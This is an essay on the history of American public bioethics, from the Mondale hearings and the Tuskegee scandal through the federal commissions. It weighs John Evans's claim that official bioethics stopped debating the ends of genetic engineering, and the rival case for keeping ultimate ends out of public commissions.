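# How bioethics set its priorities, and what that did to policy on genetic engineering, cloning, enhancement and gain-of-function research

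## What bioethics is and how it came to advise governments

Bioethics is the study of moral questions raised by medicine, biological research and the use of the technologies they produce. Its subjects include consent to treatment, experiments on human beings, the definition of death, the allocation of scarce organs and the genetic alteration of living things. Van Rensselaer Potter, a cancer researcher in Wisconsin, coined the word around 1970 and meant it to cover all the biological sciences, including ecology and agriculture. The meaning soon narrowed to medicine, health care and biomedical research, according to *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), a background paper that members of Congress requested from their research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment.

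Bioethics grew out of four older disciplines. Theologians had written for centuries about abortion, killing and the care of the dying, and were used to arguing from a view of what human life is for. Philosophers brought theories of rights and welfare, and insisted that arguments hold for people of any religion or none. Lawyers brought the doctrine of consent and, from the 1970s, a series of court cases about dying patients. The series began in 1976, when the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on whether the father of Karen Ann Quinlan, an unconscious young woman, could have her respirator withdrawn. Doctors and scientists brought the medical and scientific cases that needed judging, and were often the first to raise concerns about them.

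Bioethicists work in hospitals, universities and government. In a hospital, a committee or consultant advises on individual cases, such as whether to stop a patient's ventilator or who should speak for a patient who cannot speak. University bioethicists teach and publish, and by 1993 about twenty American universities offered degrees in the subject. In government, bioethicists sit on commissions or work for them, advising officials and the public. This government work is called public bioethics. A professor may argue for any conclusion, but a commission addresses a country whose citizens disagree about religion, and it usually has to offer a proposal that an official can approve.

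### Four kinds of question

People in bioethics have disagreed since the 1960s about which questions should come first. The choice of question matters because it determines which arguments count as relevant. If a panel has to decide whether an experiment is safe, it cannot use a witness's testimony that the experiment is degrading.

Foundational questions are about whether a society should pursue a technology, and for what ends. Procedural questions are about how to review, oversee and obtain consent for permitted work. Justice questions are about who gains, who is harmed and who decides. Safety questions are about how likely and how large the physical harms are, and whether the benefits outweigh them.

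All four kinds of question apply to human cloning, the making of a child with the same genes as another person. The foundational question is whether anyone should make a child to a chosen genetic pattern, whatever the purpose. The procedural question is which body should review a clinic's proposal, and what the clinic must tell the woman who would carry the pregnancy. The justice question is who would supply the eggs, who could afford cloning, and who besides scientists and their customers should have a say. The safety question is how many miscarriages and damaged infants would come before a healthy birth, and whether any benefit could justify them.

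In practice these kinds of objection overlap, and a speaker may raise one to hide another. A safety objection no longer applies once the technique improves enough, but someone who thinks cloning is wrong in itself will still think so however well it works.

### From heart transplants to Tuskegee

In early 1968, soon after the first human-to-human heart transplant, Senator Walter Mondale of Minnesota proposed a commission to study the social and moral effects of such advances. The Senate held seven days of hearings on his resolution in March and April (U.S. Senate, *National Commission on Health Science and Society*, 1968). People were already discussing the fertilisation of human eggs outside the body, and the press carried rumours of human cloning, according to *What's the Use?* (Brian and Cook-Deegan, 2017). Christiaan Barnard, the surgeon who had performed the first heart transplant, and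 the Stanford biochemist Arthur Kornberg told Congress that moralists would use a government commission to obstruct science. James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, disagreed, arguing that many of these decisions were more than technical and that the public had to deliberate on them.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg gave the testimony most relevant to later disputes. In *Hearings on the human impact of advance in biological science*, Lederberg (1968) opposed letting a commission make "substantive prescriptions" for the human species after a year's study. He wanted it to recommend procedures for educating the public and reaching informed decisions democratically. Three weeks later he explained why, asking whether a commission that issued moral guidelines ten or twenty years earlier would have helped Americans rethink birth control and abortion or locked them into the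 prevailing view. This early argument for leaving ends open came from a scientist who expected moral opinion to keep changing and did not want the state to fix it in place. He thought a commission should frame questions, and he suggested several, including who should pay for artificial kidneys, whether virus vaccines were safe enough and how to contain biological weapons. Justice and safety were therefore already under discussion in 1968.

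Mondale tried again in 1971, telling the Senate that the country needed "something far more official and far more public" than private study. A House subcommittee also took an interest, and in November 1972 it received a review of genetic engineering by McCullough (1972), an analyst at the Library of Congress. But the House never acted on Mondale's proposal.

In July 1972 newspapers reported that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing about 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, more than 400 of whom had syphilis. The men had joined on a promise of free treatment, food and burial. Doctors denied them penicillin long after 1945, by which time it was clearly the drug of choice, and the Service asked draft boards not to call the men up, so that the Army would not treat them. Senator Edward Kennedy, whose family foundation had recently set up one of the first bioethics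 centres, at Georgetown University, chaired hearings on this and other research abuses. After the hearings, Congress passed the *National Research Act* (1974), which created the country's first bioethics commission, usually called the National Commission, to protect people who take part in medical and behavioural studies.

The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995), a study of how societies deliberate about biomedicine, concludes that scandal in the conduct of research, rather than worry about its products, "apparently" persuaded Congress to act. The sequence of events supports this. Worry about new technology had led to hearings but no law. Reasoned criticism of research ethics had also achieved little. Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, published a now famous article on unethical experiments in 1966, but it prompted no immediate action.

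Scandal also shaped the commission's work. At most five of its eleven members could be researchers who worked with human subjects. Congress told the commission to identify the basic principles of ethical research on human beings and to draft guidelines from them, taking into account informed consent, the weighing of risks against benefits and the selection of subjects. These are mostly procedural questions, though some concern justice and safety. Congress allowed for a foundational answer on two topics. It asked in what circumstances, "if any", researchers might experiment on living fetuses, and asked the same about psychosurgery, meaning brain operations to change behaviour or emotion.

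Mondale's project survived as section 203 of the Act, a "special study" of what new biomedical and behavioural science would mean for ethics, law and society. The study had a weaker legal footing than the commission's main mandate, because Congress did not require the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare to publish or respond to it. When the commission made a recommendation under its main mandate, the Secretary had to publish it within 60 days, and then had 180 days to accept it or publish reasons for refusing.

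### The Belmont principles and the forgotten study

In *The Belmont Report* (1978), the National Commission set out the three principles behind its recommendations. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence means avoiding harm to subjects and trying to secure their well-being. Justice means distributing the benefits and burdens of research fairly. These principles are applied through informed consent, the assessment of risks and benefits, and the fair selection of subjects, respectively. The Tuskegee study had violated all three, because the doctors deceived the men, withheld a cure and took all their subjects from one disadvantaged group.

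Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher on the commission's staff, was also writing a textbook with James Childress, a scholar of religious ethics. Their *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* appeared in 1979 and sets out four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (the duty not to harm) and justice. Reasoning from a short list of principles like this is called principlism. The analyst works out what each principle requires in a given case and, where two conflict, weighs one against the other, since none has a fixed priority. When a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, for example, beneficence favours giving the blood and autonomy favours withholding it. Most principlists give autonomy more weight if the patient is a competent adult. The method suits cases with an identifiable patient or subject, but it is less obvious how to apply it to a technology whose main effects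 fall on people not yet born, or on what a society takes parenthood to be.

Those were closer to the subjects of the special study. Brian and Cook-Deegan put its length at 568 pages, call it "barely coherent" and doubt that many people know it exists. The commission had hired a contractor to do most of the work, and the contractor sent successive questionnaires to 121 consultants during 1976. Pollsters also questioned 1,679 adults, and 25 scientists and scholars met for a four-day colloquium.

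The commissioners' summary, which the government published as the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (1979), touches on all four kinds of question. The commissioners traced conflicts over technology to "quite different views of the human image" and of the state. They asked who would get expensive new treatments first, called for early warning of harmful side effects, and wanted the public to take part in decisions. They recommended a new advisory commission, not dominated by health professionals, to help society decide who should settle these issues.

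The commissioners also reported no significant opposition to further research among their respondents, and even less support for a moratorium. This counts against the idea that experts ignored an anxious public's demands for a halt, but approval of research in general is weak evidence about opinion on any one technique. The commissioners pointed to the dispute over recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources), which had surprised even the scientists closest to the work.

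After the recommendation for a broader commission, Congress and later presidents set up a series of general bioethics bodies. The Institute of Medicine lists their dates and reports, as does *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, by Wolf, Charo and colleagues.

| Years at work | Body | Set up by | Selected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | National Commission | Congress | *Research on the Fetus* (1975); *The Belmont Report* (1978) |
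| 1978–80 | Ethics Advisory Board | Department of Health, Education and Welfare | Report on research with human in vitro fertilisation (1979) |
| 1980–83 | President's Commission | Congress | *Defining Death* (1981); *Splicing Life*, on human genetic engineering (1982) |
| 1988–89 | Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee | Congress | None; its congressional overseers deadlocked |
| 1996–2001 | National Bioethics Advisory Commission | President Clinton | *Cloning Human Beings* (1997) |
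| 2001–09 | President's Council on Bioethics | President George W. Bush | *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002); *Beyond Therapy*, on enhancement (2003) |
| 2009–17 | Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues | President Obama | *New Directions*, on synthetic biology (2010) |

In the five years after 2017, as Wolf and colleagues complained, no president appointed another.

### How an argument becomes a rule

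These bodies could only advise. An argument becomes binding only through a policy tool, and in the United States these tools differ greatly in their reach and in the political effort they take.

A statute can bind everyone in the country, but it normally needs majorities in both houses of Congress and the president's signature. A funding condition binds only those who take the money, so a privately funded laboratory can escape it. The 1974 Act, for example, requires an institution that applies for a Public Health Service grant for research on human subjects to have an institutional review board, a committee that examines such research to protect the subjects. An appropriations rider is a clause in an annual spending law that forbids an agency to spend money on something, and it lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress first used one in 1996 to keep federal health money out of research that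 destroys human embryos.

An agency can issue a guideline without a vote in Congress. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which reviewed human gene transfer experiments, said in its guidance that it would not, for the time being, consider proposals to alter germline cells, whose genes pass to descendants. Professional norms have no legal force, but scientists may still follow them. For example, molecular biologists paused some of their own gene-splicing experiments before they met at Asilomar, California, in 1975.

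Since some levers are so much easier to pull than others, the existence of a rule says little about which argument produced it. Four tests help:

1. The argument came before the decision.
2. The instrument itself (the statute, order or guideline) states the argument as a reason.
3. The limits of the rule match that reason. A ban that rests on human dignity but covers only federally funded laboratories is a poor match.
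4. Rival causes, such as a scandal, an organised interest or an easy lever, do not explain the result as well.

A rule can pass all four tests and still leave doubt about whether an argument influenced it, because officials do not always act on the reasons they give. The tests are better at ruling influence out. By these tests, Mondale's argument accounts for section 203 of the 1974 Act and not much else, since the rest of the commission's mandate follows the issues raised by the Tuskegee scandal.

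The rules on fetal research are harder to explain. The National Commission reported in May 1975, and by July the department had turned its recommendations into regulations. The timing and content are both consistent with the commission having influenced policy. But the Office of Technology Assessment attributes the speed to the clause that forced the Secretary to accept the recommendations or explain why not, while the Institute of Medicine gives at least as much weight to the department's own need for regulations. The response to the commission's later reports suggests that good arguments were not enough. Officials largely ignored its work on psychosurgery and never completed the rules it wanted for research on people in mental institutions, although the same clause applied.

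A government can restrict research without stating an argument against it. Federal regulations required an Ethics Advisory Board to review any project on human in vitro fertilisation before the government could fund it. The board's 1979 report set out conditions under which such research would be acceptable. In 1980 the department disbanded the board, partly because officials thought that the new President's Commission duplicated it, and no administration revived it during the following decade. As a result, no project could get the review it needed for funding. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that scientists, knowing this, held back more than 100 grant applications between 1980 and 1987. Moral objections to embryo research may well explain why the Reagan and Bush administrations did not revive the board, but without a board they did not have to defend those objections in a rule.

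## The case that bioethics stopped asking what technology is for

In *Playing God?* (2002), the sociologist John Evans argued that during the 1970s and 1980s American public bioethics stopped asking what people should use human genetic engineering to achieve. Scientists and theologians had debated that question in public in the 1960s. By the 1980s, on his account, official commissions asked only whether the technology served a short list of goals that they took for granted. Evans considers this a loss. He attributes it to a contest between professions and to the kind of argument that government officials found useful, and he does not accept that modern rationality or the growing variety of American beliefs made it inevitable.

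### Thick and thin debate

Evans takes his central distinction from the German sociologist Max Weber. Ritola quotes the definitions in a 2003 review of *Playing God?*. In a substantively rational argument, people consider whether an act is consistent with ultimate ends or values, so they debate means and ends together. In a formally rational argument, they take the ends as given and consider whether the act is the most effective way to reach them. Evans calls a debate thick if it includes argument about ends and thin if it does not.

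Suppose a clinic offers to alter an embryo's genes to make the child more intelligent. In a thick debate, people could ask whether a society should want this and how it would affect the relationship between parents and children. In a thin debate, they would take goals such as health and free choice for granted, and ask whether the procedure is safe and whether the parents understand it.

His other main idea comes from the sociology of professions. Professions compete for tasks, and Evans says a profession has jurisdiction over a task when it has secure control of it. His example, in Evans (2022), *A Critical History of Bioethics*, is dealing with misbehaving children, which was once the clergy's job and is now disputed between psychologists and psychiatrists. Judging the ethics of new biology is also a task, and whoever has the power to assign it will favour a profession whose reasoning they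 can use, so an argument can disappear from official debate even though no one has refuted it.

### From the ideal man to gene therapy

When the structure of DNA was discovered in 1953, some scientists still hoped to improve the human species, but without the compulsion and racial ranking of the older eugenics. They could now imagine changing genes directly instead of influencing who had children with whom. In *The Human Gene Editing Debate* (2020), Evans quotes the biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who foresaw "a new eugenics" that would raise all of the unfit "to the highest genetic level". The geneticist Bentley Glass predicted in 1970 that parents would one day have no "right to burden society with a malformed or a mentally incompetent child". These were thick arguments, because the scientists were telling the public what human beings ought to become.

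Theologians regarded that as their subject. Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian, accused the scientists of preaching a "surrogate theology", and said one of them had derived what people should do from what they can do. Both sides were still writing for the public rather than for a government body. The public was paying more attention and had begun to blame scientists for the Vietnam War and pollution.

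Scientists then narrowed their claims. In 1970 the microbiologist Bernard Davis complained in *Science* that "irresponsible hyperbole" about genetics had already affected research funding, and he described the purpose of the work as relieving disease rather than perfecting humanity. Another scientist wanted to replace the phrase "genetic engineering", which had a "revolting connotation" for many people, with "gene therapy". Theodore Friedmann and Richard Roblin adopted the new phrase in a 1972 article that opened with the 1,500 or more human diseases known to be genetic and did not discuss enhancement.

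The evidence that the retreat was strategic is good here, because some of the scientists wrote down their motives. But they also had a technical reason to retreat. The genetic diseases they understood each came from an error in a single gene, whereas intelligence depends on many genes interacting in ways that nobody could explain. That alone could have led Davis to doubt that anyone would ever engineer intelligence, even if he never considered publicity.

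*Playing God?* then makes a more doubtful claim, that scientists facing the threat of legislation steered the debate towards advisory commissions, which could not regulate them and tended to treat ends as settled. *Squelching moral debate* (Lammers 2002), a sympathetic review, adds that legislators were content with this because they feared the controversy and doubted their own expertise. Yet Barnard and Kornberg had opposed even a study commission, and Congress created one more because of the Tuskegee scandal than because of any plan by geneticists. Evans's 2022 retelling, in which scientists try to keep the government out but fail, and scandal provides the final push for a commission, fits these events better. Lederberg comes closest to the scientists described in the original theory because he wanted a commission to keep to procedures, but he was not trying to protect research from the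 public.

### Why officials preferred fixed principles

As Evans reads the Belmont Report, the members of the National Commission claimed to have found values that Americans already shared, rather than to be choosing values for the country. Officials could then apply the three Belmont principles without appearing to choose any ends themselves. Once these principles, later expanded to four, had become the accepted ends, the only question left about a technology was how well it served them.

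Evans gives several reasons why this suited a bureaucracy. Unelected officials cannot be seen to promote their own values, and he asks readers to imagine the outcry if the director of the NIH set policy by consulting personal moral beliefs. A short list of principles also makes a decision look like a calculation that outsiders can check. The four principles fit a legal system in which people may pursue their own good until they harm someone else. Doctors and scientists could accept them too, since doing good and avoiding harm were already the ethics of medicine. Many arguments were available, and officials kept using the ones that helped them do their work, which did not require a conspiracy.

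People with other concerns had to restate them in terms bioethics accepted. Someone might object, for example, that trials of cochlear implants, which give deaf people a sense of sound, will teach society to think less of deaf people. A research review board looks at harm to individual subjects, so the objector has to redescribe this worry about society as an injury to a subject. Similarly, bioethicists looking for an objection to germline modification other than its dangers could find little except that people not yet born have not consented to it. Evans thinks this is a poor way to describe what one generation owes the next.

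Evans, in *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics* (2020), distinguishes a fair translation, which simplifies a religious idea but keeps its core, from a "transmutation", which takes a minor part of the idea that happens to match an accepted principle and treats it as the whole. His example is the presidential commission of the early 1980s that produced *Splicing Life*. It treated the worry about "playing God" as one about safety. The commissioners have some defence, because the phrase is very hard to define. Ritola points out that if every manipulation of nature counts as playing God, people do it daily, and if only supernatural acts count, nobody ever will. A commission that wanted to use the objection had to give it some definite meaning, though it didn't have to choose safety.

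Evans argues that theologians mostly left official bioethics because they wanted to discuss what a human being is or what medicine is for, not because they used religious language. Many of them had already switched to secular terms by the early 1970s, and a secular philosopher with the same interests would have fared no better.

### What the citations can show

To trace these changes, Evans analysed citation patterns in the literature on human genetic engineering from the late 1950s to 1995. He divided the literature into four periods with roughly equal numbers of publications and used the citations to identify alliances among the participants. Paul Root Wolpe's *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?* (2003) gives the dates as 1959 to 1974, but Evans has written that the book goes up to 1995. Evans also studied documents and interviews from two commissions that wrote about genetic engineering,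 one set up by the government and one by the United Methodist Church. The comparison is useful because the two commissions addressed the same topic for different audiences.

Citations are good evidence of whom other authors thought worth answering, but weaker evidence of why an argument lost ground. A theologian might stop being cited because officials had no use for theology, because critics had found the arguments weak, or because attention had moved to the first clinical trials. Another possible cause, which Ritola mentions, is that applied ethics was growing throughout philosophy at the time for reasons unrelated to genetics. A count of citations also cannot show that any argument changed a rule, which would require examining the rules themselves.

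Ritola also finds Evans's central distinction muddled. In places Evans writes as if substantive rationality meant judging acts by their intrinsic character and formal rationality meant judging them by their consequences. But someone who judges only by consequences can still argue about which consequences are worth having. Evans also classes autonomy and justice as principles about intrinsic rightness. By his own definition that would put them in the thick debate, yet they are two of the four principles on the thin list. The distinction is sounder if it depends only on whether participants may challenge the ends, and most of Evans's history requires only that version.

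### Four arguments for debating ends

Evans does not say which ends a society should choose, but several philosophers have tried to. Their arguments are the strongest reason to think that safety, consent and fairness leave something out.

In 1972 Daniel Callahan, co-founder of the Hastings Center, an early bioethics institute in New York State, called for "general, comprehensive, and universal norms for 'the human'". His essay "Minimalist Ethics" (1981) criticised the view that people may do as they like provided they harm nobody else. He thought this view had merit as a restraint on government, but complained that Americans had come to treat it as the whole of morality and no longer judged what people did with their freedom. One premise of his argument, that a right to do something does not make it good to do, is hard to deny. The other is that a society needs some shared idea of a good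 life to make common decisions, such as how much medicine to pay for. Liberals object that in a divided country this would be the majority's idea, and minorities would have to live under it. Callahan could answer that moral discussion need not end in coercion, but then it is unclear what a commission drafting rules should take from that discussion.

Leon Kass, trained as a physician and a biochemist, made his best-known argument in "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997), written after the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now accept things that once revolted them, but he thought repugnance sometimes expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. Few people could fully explain what is wrong with incest or cannibalism, and few feel they need to. He also argued that a cloned child would live in the shadow of a life already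 lived, and that its parents would be making a child to specification instead of begetting one. These reasons rest on a view of dignity as a worth that belongs to human life as a whole, including birth, sex and mortality, and not just to the power of choice, so that people can degrade themselves even by acts they consent to.

The usual reply is that many people once felt the same revulsion at marriage between races. Telling wise repugnance from prejudice requires a further test, and the judgment then rests entirely on that test. The philosopher Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept in medical ethics because it adds nothing to respect for persons and their autonomy. Her complaint is fair about many uses of the word but less fair about Kass's, since he used it to condemn things that people freely choose. His concept of dignity has content, but many citizens reject it.

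Jonathan Moreno, a historian of bioethics, has a different complaint, that conservatives who fear the technological attitude have no way of telling a dangerous technology from a car or a vaccine. In reply, The New Atlantis' *Bioethics Without Ethics* distinguishes mastering nature from mastering human nature, and points out that opponents of embryonic stem cell research had a clear criterion, the destruction of embryos. That criterion would not rule out a cloning technique that destroyed no embryos, so Kass would still need his account of dignity to oppose one.

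Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher, normally held that philosophers in a pluralistic society should leave ideas of the good life to individuals, but he made an exception in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). He argued that people can see themselves as authors of their own lives partly because nobody designed the body they started with. He called this the difference between the grown and the made. A teenager can argue with her parents about how they raised her and may reject their plans, but she cannot do the same with a genetic change they chose for her, so she and her designers never stand on an equal footing. Habermas would still allow a genetic change to prevent a grave disease, because one can presume that the future person would agree to it.

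Habermas's critics reply that nobody chooses their own genes, and that a chance combination is no more a person's own work than a planned one. Genes also influence a life without determining it, and some effects of upbringing are just as hard to undo. His argument then depends heavily on a prediction that people who knew their parents had designed them would feel less free or less equal, and he had no such people to ask. Still, of the four arguments, his is the one a liberal commission could most easily use, because he appeals to equality between persons, which liberals already accept, and asks what it depends on.

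Michael Sandel, a political philosopher who sat on Kass's Council, thought that arguments from autonomy and fairness did not explain why enhancement troubles people. Even a safe enhancement available to everyone would worry him. In *The Case Against Perfection* (an essay in 2004, then a book in 2007), he objected to enhancement because it expresses a drive to mastery that leaves no room for the "giftedness" of life, by which he meant that our talents are not wholly our own doing. He thought that parents who design a child lose some of their openness to whoever the child turns out to be. He also saw a political harm. Successful people who know they were lucky have a reason to share with the less fortunate, and Sandel feared that people who had chosen their advantages would feel they owed nothing.

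The standard objection is that malaria and childhood cancer are also unchosen, and nobody calls them gifts. Sandel answered that medicine respects what is given because it restores natural functions. He therefore needs a firm line between healing and enhancing, and vaccination is hard to classify because it gives healthy people a resistance they did not have. The philosopher Frances Kamm has questioned whether a desire for mastery is wrong when the thing to be mastered is bad. The claim about solidarity is a prediction that nobody has yet been able to test on a society of enhanced people.

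### Wolpe's objections and Evans's replies

Wolpe, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, called *Playing God?* "excellent if imperfect". One of his objections was to how Evans decides who counts as a bioethicist. Evans sorts authors into scientists, theologians, bioethicists and other groups, and, as Wolpe reads him, anyone who does not argue in the formally rational way is not a bioethicist. That would exclude Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom almost all bioethicists regard as founders of their field, and also Kass, whom a president had just chosen to chair a bioethics council. Fletcher is an especially relevant example because he argued about ends in favour of the technology, saying that deliberately designed reproduction was more human than leaving it to chance.

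This objection seriously weakens the case, because if bioethicists are defined as people who don't question ends, the finding that they don't question ends is true by definition. Evans has kept much the same definition. In 2020 he still described the bioethicist as a new kind of professional, distinct from philosophers and theologians, who works with established ends. The objection does not refute the institutional claim that people who argued in this way came to dominate commissions and review boards. One can check that claim by looking at the members and their reports.

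Wolpe also doubted that the first commission changed the form of moral argument. He thought its language differed little from that of the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Declaration of Helsinki of 1964, two earlier statements on the ethics of human experiments, and almost all these documents carefully discuss human dignity and the purposes of science. The National Commission's special study, which remarks on rival views of the human image, supports his view. But officials were free to ignore that study, and the recommendations they had to answer were mostly procedural, much as Evans would expect.

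Wolpe wrote that outside the commissions, bioethicists argue about ultimate ends "virtually endlessly" in journals, at conferences and on the radio. Evans has in effect conceded the point, though without naming Wolpe. He now divides bioethics into four jurisdictions: hospital consultation, research ethics, public policy and what he calls cultural bioethics, the attempt to persuade the public about values apart from any particular policy. He puts most purely academic work in cultural bioethics, where debate about ends continues. Principlism is most firmly established in hospitals and research review. Evans's theory is now narrower and better. It implies only that people who write rules rarely consider what technology is for, and no longer that bioethicists as a body stopped asking.

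Wolpe also questions whether any of this is a fault, since perhaps a commission in a liberal democracy ought to leave ultimate ends to citizens, who can debate them in newspapers, from pulpits and "around watercoolers". Gilbert Meilaender, a theologian who served on Kass's Council from 2002 to 2009, defends the opposite practice in *On Bioethics in Public*, published in The New Atlantis. President Bush's order asked the Council for "fundamental inquiry" and freed it from having to agree. Meilaender says that the Council did go back to debating ends, so a commission can do it. He also admits that such a body rarely reaches agreement and is unlikely to make many policy recommendations.

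Evans accepts part of Wolpe's point. He writes that officials should not build a theologian's idea of autonomy into policy unless most of the population shares it. But he applies the same standard to the four principles, and says nobody has ever established that the public would choose these ends. In *The History and Future of Bioethics* (2012) he had already described a profession in crisis, with policymakers less willing to take its advice and many observers dismissing the debate as an extension of party politics. He proposed that bioethicists give up some of their work and change how they argue, using social science to find out what the public values. Surveys would reveal which principles only professionals hold, but they would help less with a technology that most people have never thought about. Evans also leaves open how large a majority should be enough.

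### Slopes and barriers

In *The Human Gene Editing Debate*, Evans pictures the debate as a slope, with somatic gene therapy at the top and a eugenic society at the bottom. Almost everyone accepts somatic therapy, which treats a patient without affecting descendants. Critics in the 1970s feared the dehumanised world of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. After many of them left the debate, the usual fear became the world of the 1997 film *Gattaca*, in which genetic selection fixes people in unequal classes. The newer fear is about fairness, and it fits the four principles much more easily.

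A barrier stops the slide by setting a limit that people can defend because the acts on either side are clearly different. Barriers fail when the difference becomes one of degree or has no moral weight. If relieving suffering justifies treating a predisposition to heart disease, it is hard to see why it would not justify treating a predisposition to cancer. Evans thinks academics are especially prone to slide because their profession rewards consistency. A barrier also weakens when people bring in a value that applies to acts on both sides. For example, the line between somatic and germline modification looks strong if the difference between changing a patient and changing the species matters, but weaker if all that matters is preventing disease safely.

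In *Setting ethical limits on human gene editing after the fall* (2021), Evans concluded that this line no longer worked and that nothing had replaced it. He wrote as a participant in the debate, having sat on the National Academies committee that reported on human genome editing in 2017. His advice had become more pragmatic. He now thought people should defend the strongest barrier they can find near their real position, even if the case for it differs from their own deepest reasons. One barrier he proposed would let parents raise a child's trait only as far as the population median. This limit rests on fairness, a value still accepted in the thin debate. He still makes his older complaint, though. *Are we ready?* (Ricks, 2021) quotes his warning that scientists who do not ask why they are using these tools risk sliding into "what can be done should be done".

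Evans says that this debate has "a fairly strong influence on what actually happens", because few scientists want to be seen as rogues and because academics supply the distinctions that legislators use. His evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. He mentions a bioethicist who testified to the Senate, and the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and cited a National Academies report in his defence. People involved with the report say that the scientist misread it, and he may have cited it without being guided by it. A better test would be to see how rules change over time. If Evans is right, a rule based only on safety should loosen as the technique improves, while a rule based on a view about what the technology should be used for should stay the same.

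## The case for keeping ultimate ends out of public commissions

There are serious arguments for Wolpe's suggestion that commissions in a liberal democracy should leave ultimate ends to citizens, some from political philosophy and some from people who worked on commissions. These arguments concern official bodies, whose advice can become law for people who reject the religion or philosophy behind it. Defenders of the suggestion do not want anyone to stop arguing about what human life is for.

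### Reasons that citizens can share

The American political philosopher John Rawls gave the fullest version of the argument in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought that people in a free country would never agree on one view of the good life, because honest and intelligent people weigh complicated evidence differently and bring different experience to it. He saw this disagreement as a normal result of freedom. A state that enforces one group's doctrine coerces everyone else on grounds they can reasonably reject. Rawls concluded that on fundamental political questions officials should rely on values citizens can share, such as liberty and equality, and on ordinary evidence and settled science. He called this public reason. In a 1997 essay he added that people may bring religious arguments into political debate at any time, provided that public reasons for the same policy follow in due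 course.

Suppose a commission is considering whether to allow the sale of kidneys. One member opposes it because the body belongs to God, and another because markets corrupt whatever is sold in them. Neither reason will persuade a citizen who doesn't share the belief behind it. The commission can still recommend a ban if it finds that buyers would exploit people in debt, since almost everyone has some reason to object to that. The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress a similar justification for having commissions. Its former director, John Gibbons, said that no single church or culture could offer guidance acceptable to everyone in such a pluralistic nation, so these questions end up with the government.

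Public reason excludes less than Evans's thin debate does. Equality between citizens is itself an end, and a commission that followed Rawls could discuss what equality requires of parents who design their children, which is the question Habermas raised. But it could not base a recommendation on Kass's account of the dignity of natural birth unless it found other support for the recommendation.

One difficulty is that Rawls applied the duty strictly only to constitutional essentials and basic justice, and he named museum funding and wilderness protection as matters outside it. NIH funding for a line of research looks rather like museum funding, so defenders of procedural commissions need a broader rule than the one Rawls insisted on. Sandel raised a second difficulty when he criticised Rawls on abortion. If an embryo has the moral status of a child, a state that permits its destruction while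 declining to discuss its status has already assumed an answer. Rawls could reply that a state can weigh respect for human life against the equality of women without settling the metaphysics. But that reply is less useful for an embryo in a laboratory dish, because no woman's pregnancy is at stake.

### Agreeing about cases

People who disagree about moral theory may still agree on what to do. For example, Beauchamp leaned towards utilitarianism, which judges acts or rules by their consequences, and Childress towards the view that some duties hold whatever the consequences. They could write a textbook together because they thought both theories supported the same four principles. In later editions they argued that the principles came from a common morality, a set of basic norms that all morally serious people accept.

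Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin thought agreement began with particular cases. Jonsen, a former Jesuit, was a member of the National Commission, and Toulmin, a philosopher, was a consultant to it. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) they recalled that the commissioners usually agreed about which experiments were acceptable, but gave different and sometimes incompatible reasons. Jonsen and Toulmin thought the commissioners were more certain of these shared judgments than of any principle. They compared the commission's method to casuistry, an old practice in Catholic moral theology that starts with clear cases and works by analogy towards doubtful ones.

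In its 1977 report on research with children, the commission set conditions for studies without having to say what childhood is for. Nearly everyone would let researchers weigh and measure healthy children if the parents agree, and nobody would let them give healthy children a dangerous drug out of curiosity. The hard cases are in between, such as a test that carries slightly more than minimal risk and cannot help the child, but could help others with the same disease. The commissioners sorted studies by risk and by whether the child might benefit, and set stricter conditions as the risk rose or the benefit disappeared.

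In *Bioethics Commissions*, a study for the Institute of Medicine, Gray (1995) attributes this agreement partly to the way the members worked together as well. The commission had only four months to report on fetal research, and its members were deeply divided over abortion. They included Kenneth Ryan, the head of obstetrics at Harvard, and David Louisell, a law professor who strongly opposed abortion. The members met for two days a month, had dinner together on the first night, and went through staff drafts line by line. They came to take one another's views seriously and looked for recommendations they could all support.

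This history complicates Evans's account. The reports on fetuses, prisoners and children all came out before the Belmont Report, so the commissioners did not simply deduce their rules from an official list of principles. Beauchamp and Childress would answer that members needed general norms to tell which features of a case mattered. Either way, the commission did not address ultimate ends, as Evans says, but this seems to have been because its members could make progress without doing so.

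Casuistry needs clear cases to start from, which limits its usefulness for new technology. Everyone on the National Commission agreed that a child in an experiment is a person whom researchers must protect. The dispute over embryos is about which clear case is nearest, with some people thinking it is a child and others thinking it is donated tissue.

In *Deciding Together* (1995), Moreno asked what authority such agreement has. He drew on the philosopher John Dewey, who saw moral inquiry as something a community does together and keeps revising. On this view, a commission's consensus has some authority if its members have heard opposing views and others can reopen the question later. Agreement among like-minded people has much less, so it matters a great deal who appoints the members and how.

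### What the assessments measured

Assessments of the American commissions are mostly favourable, though they measured different things. The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the four federal bodies that existed before 1990, compared them with state and foreign ones, and held a one-day workshop in December 1992 with people who had worked on them or used their reports. Its staff thought three of the four had succeeded, and credited adequate money and staff, freedom from political interference, open proceedings, and members with varied expertise and little ideology. One of the three was the Ethics Advisory Board, which the department had disbanded after about two years, so the staff cannot have judged success by lasting effect on policy.

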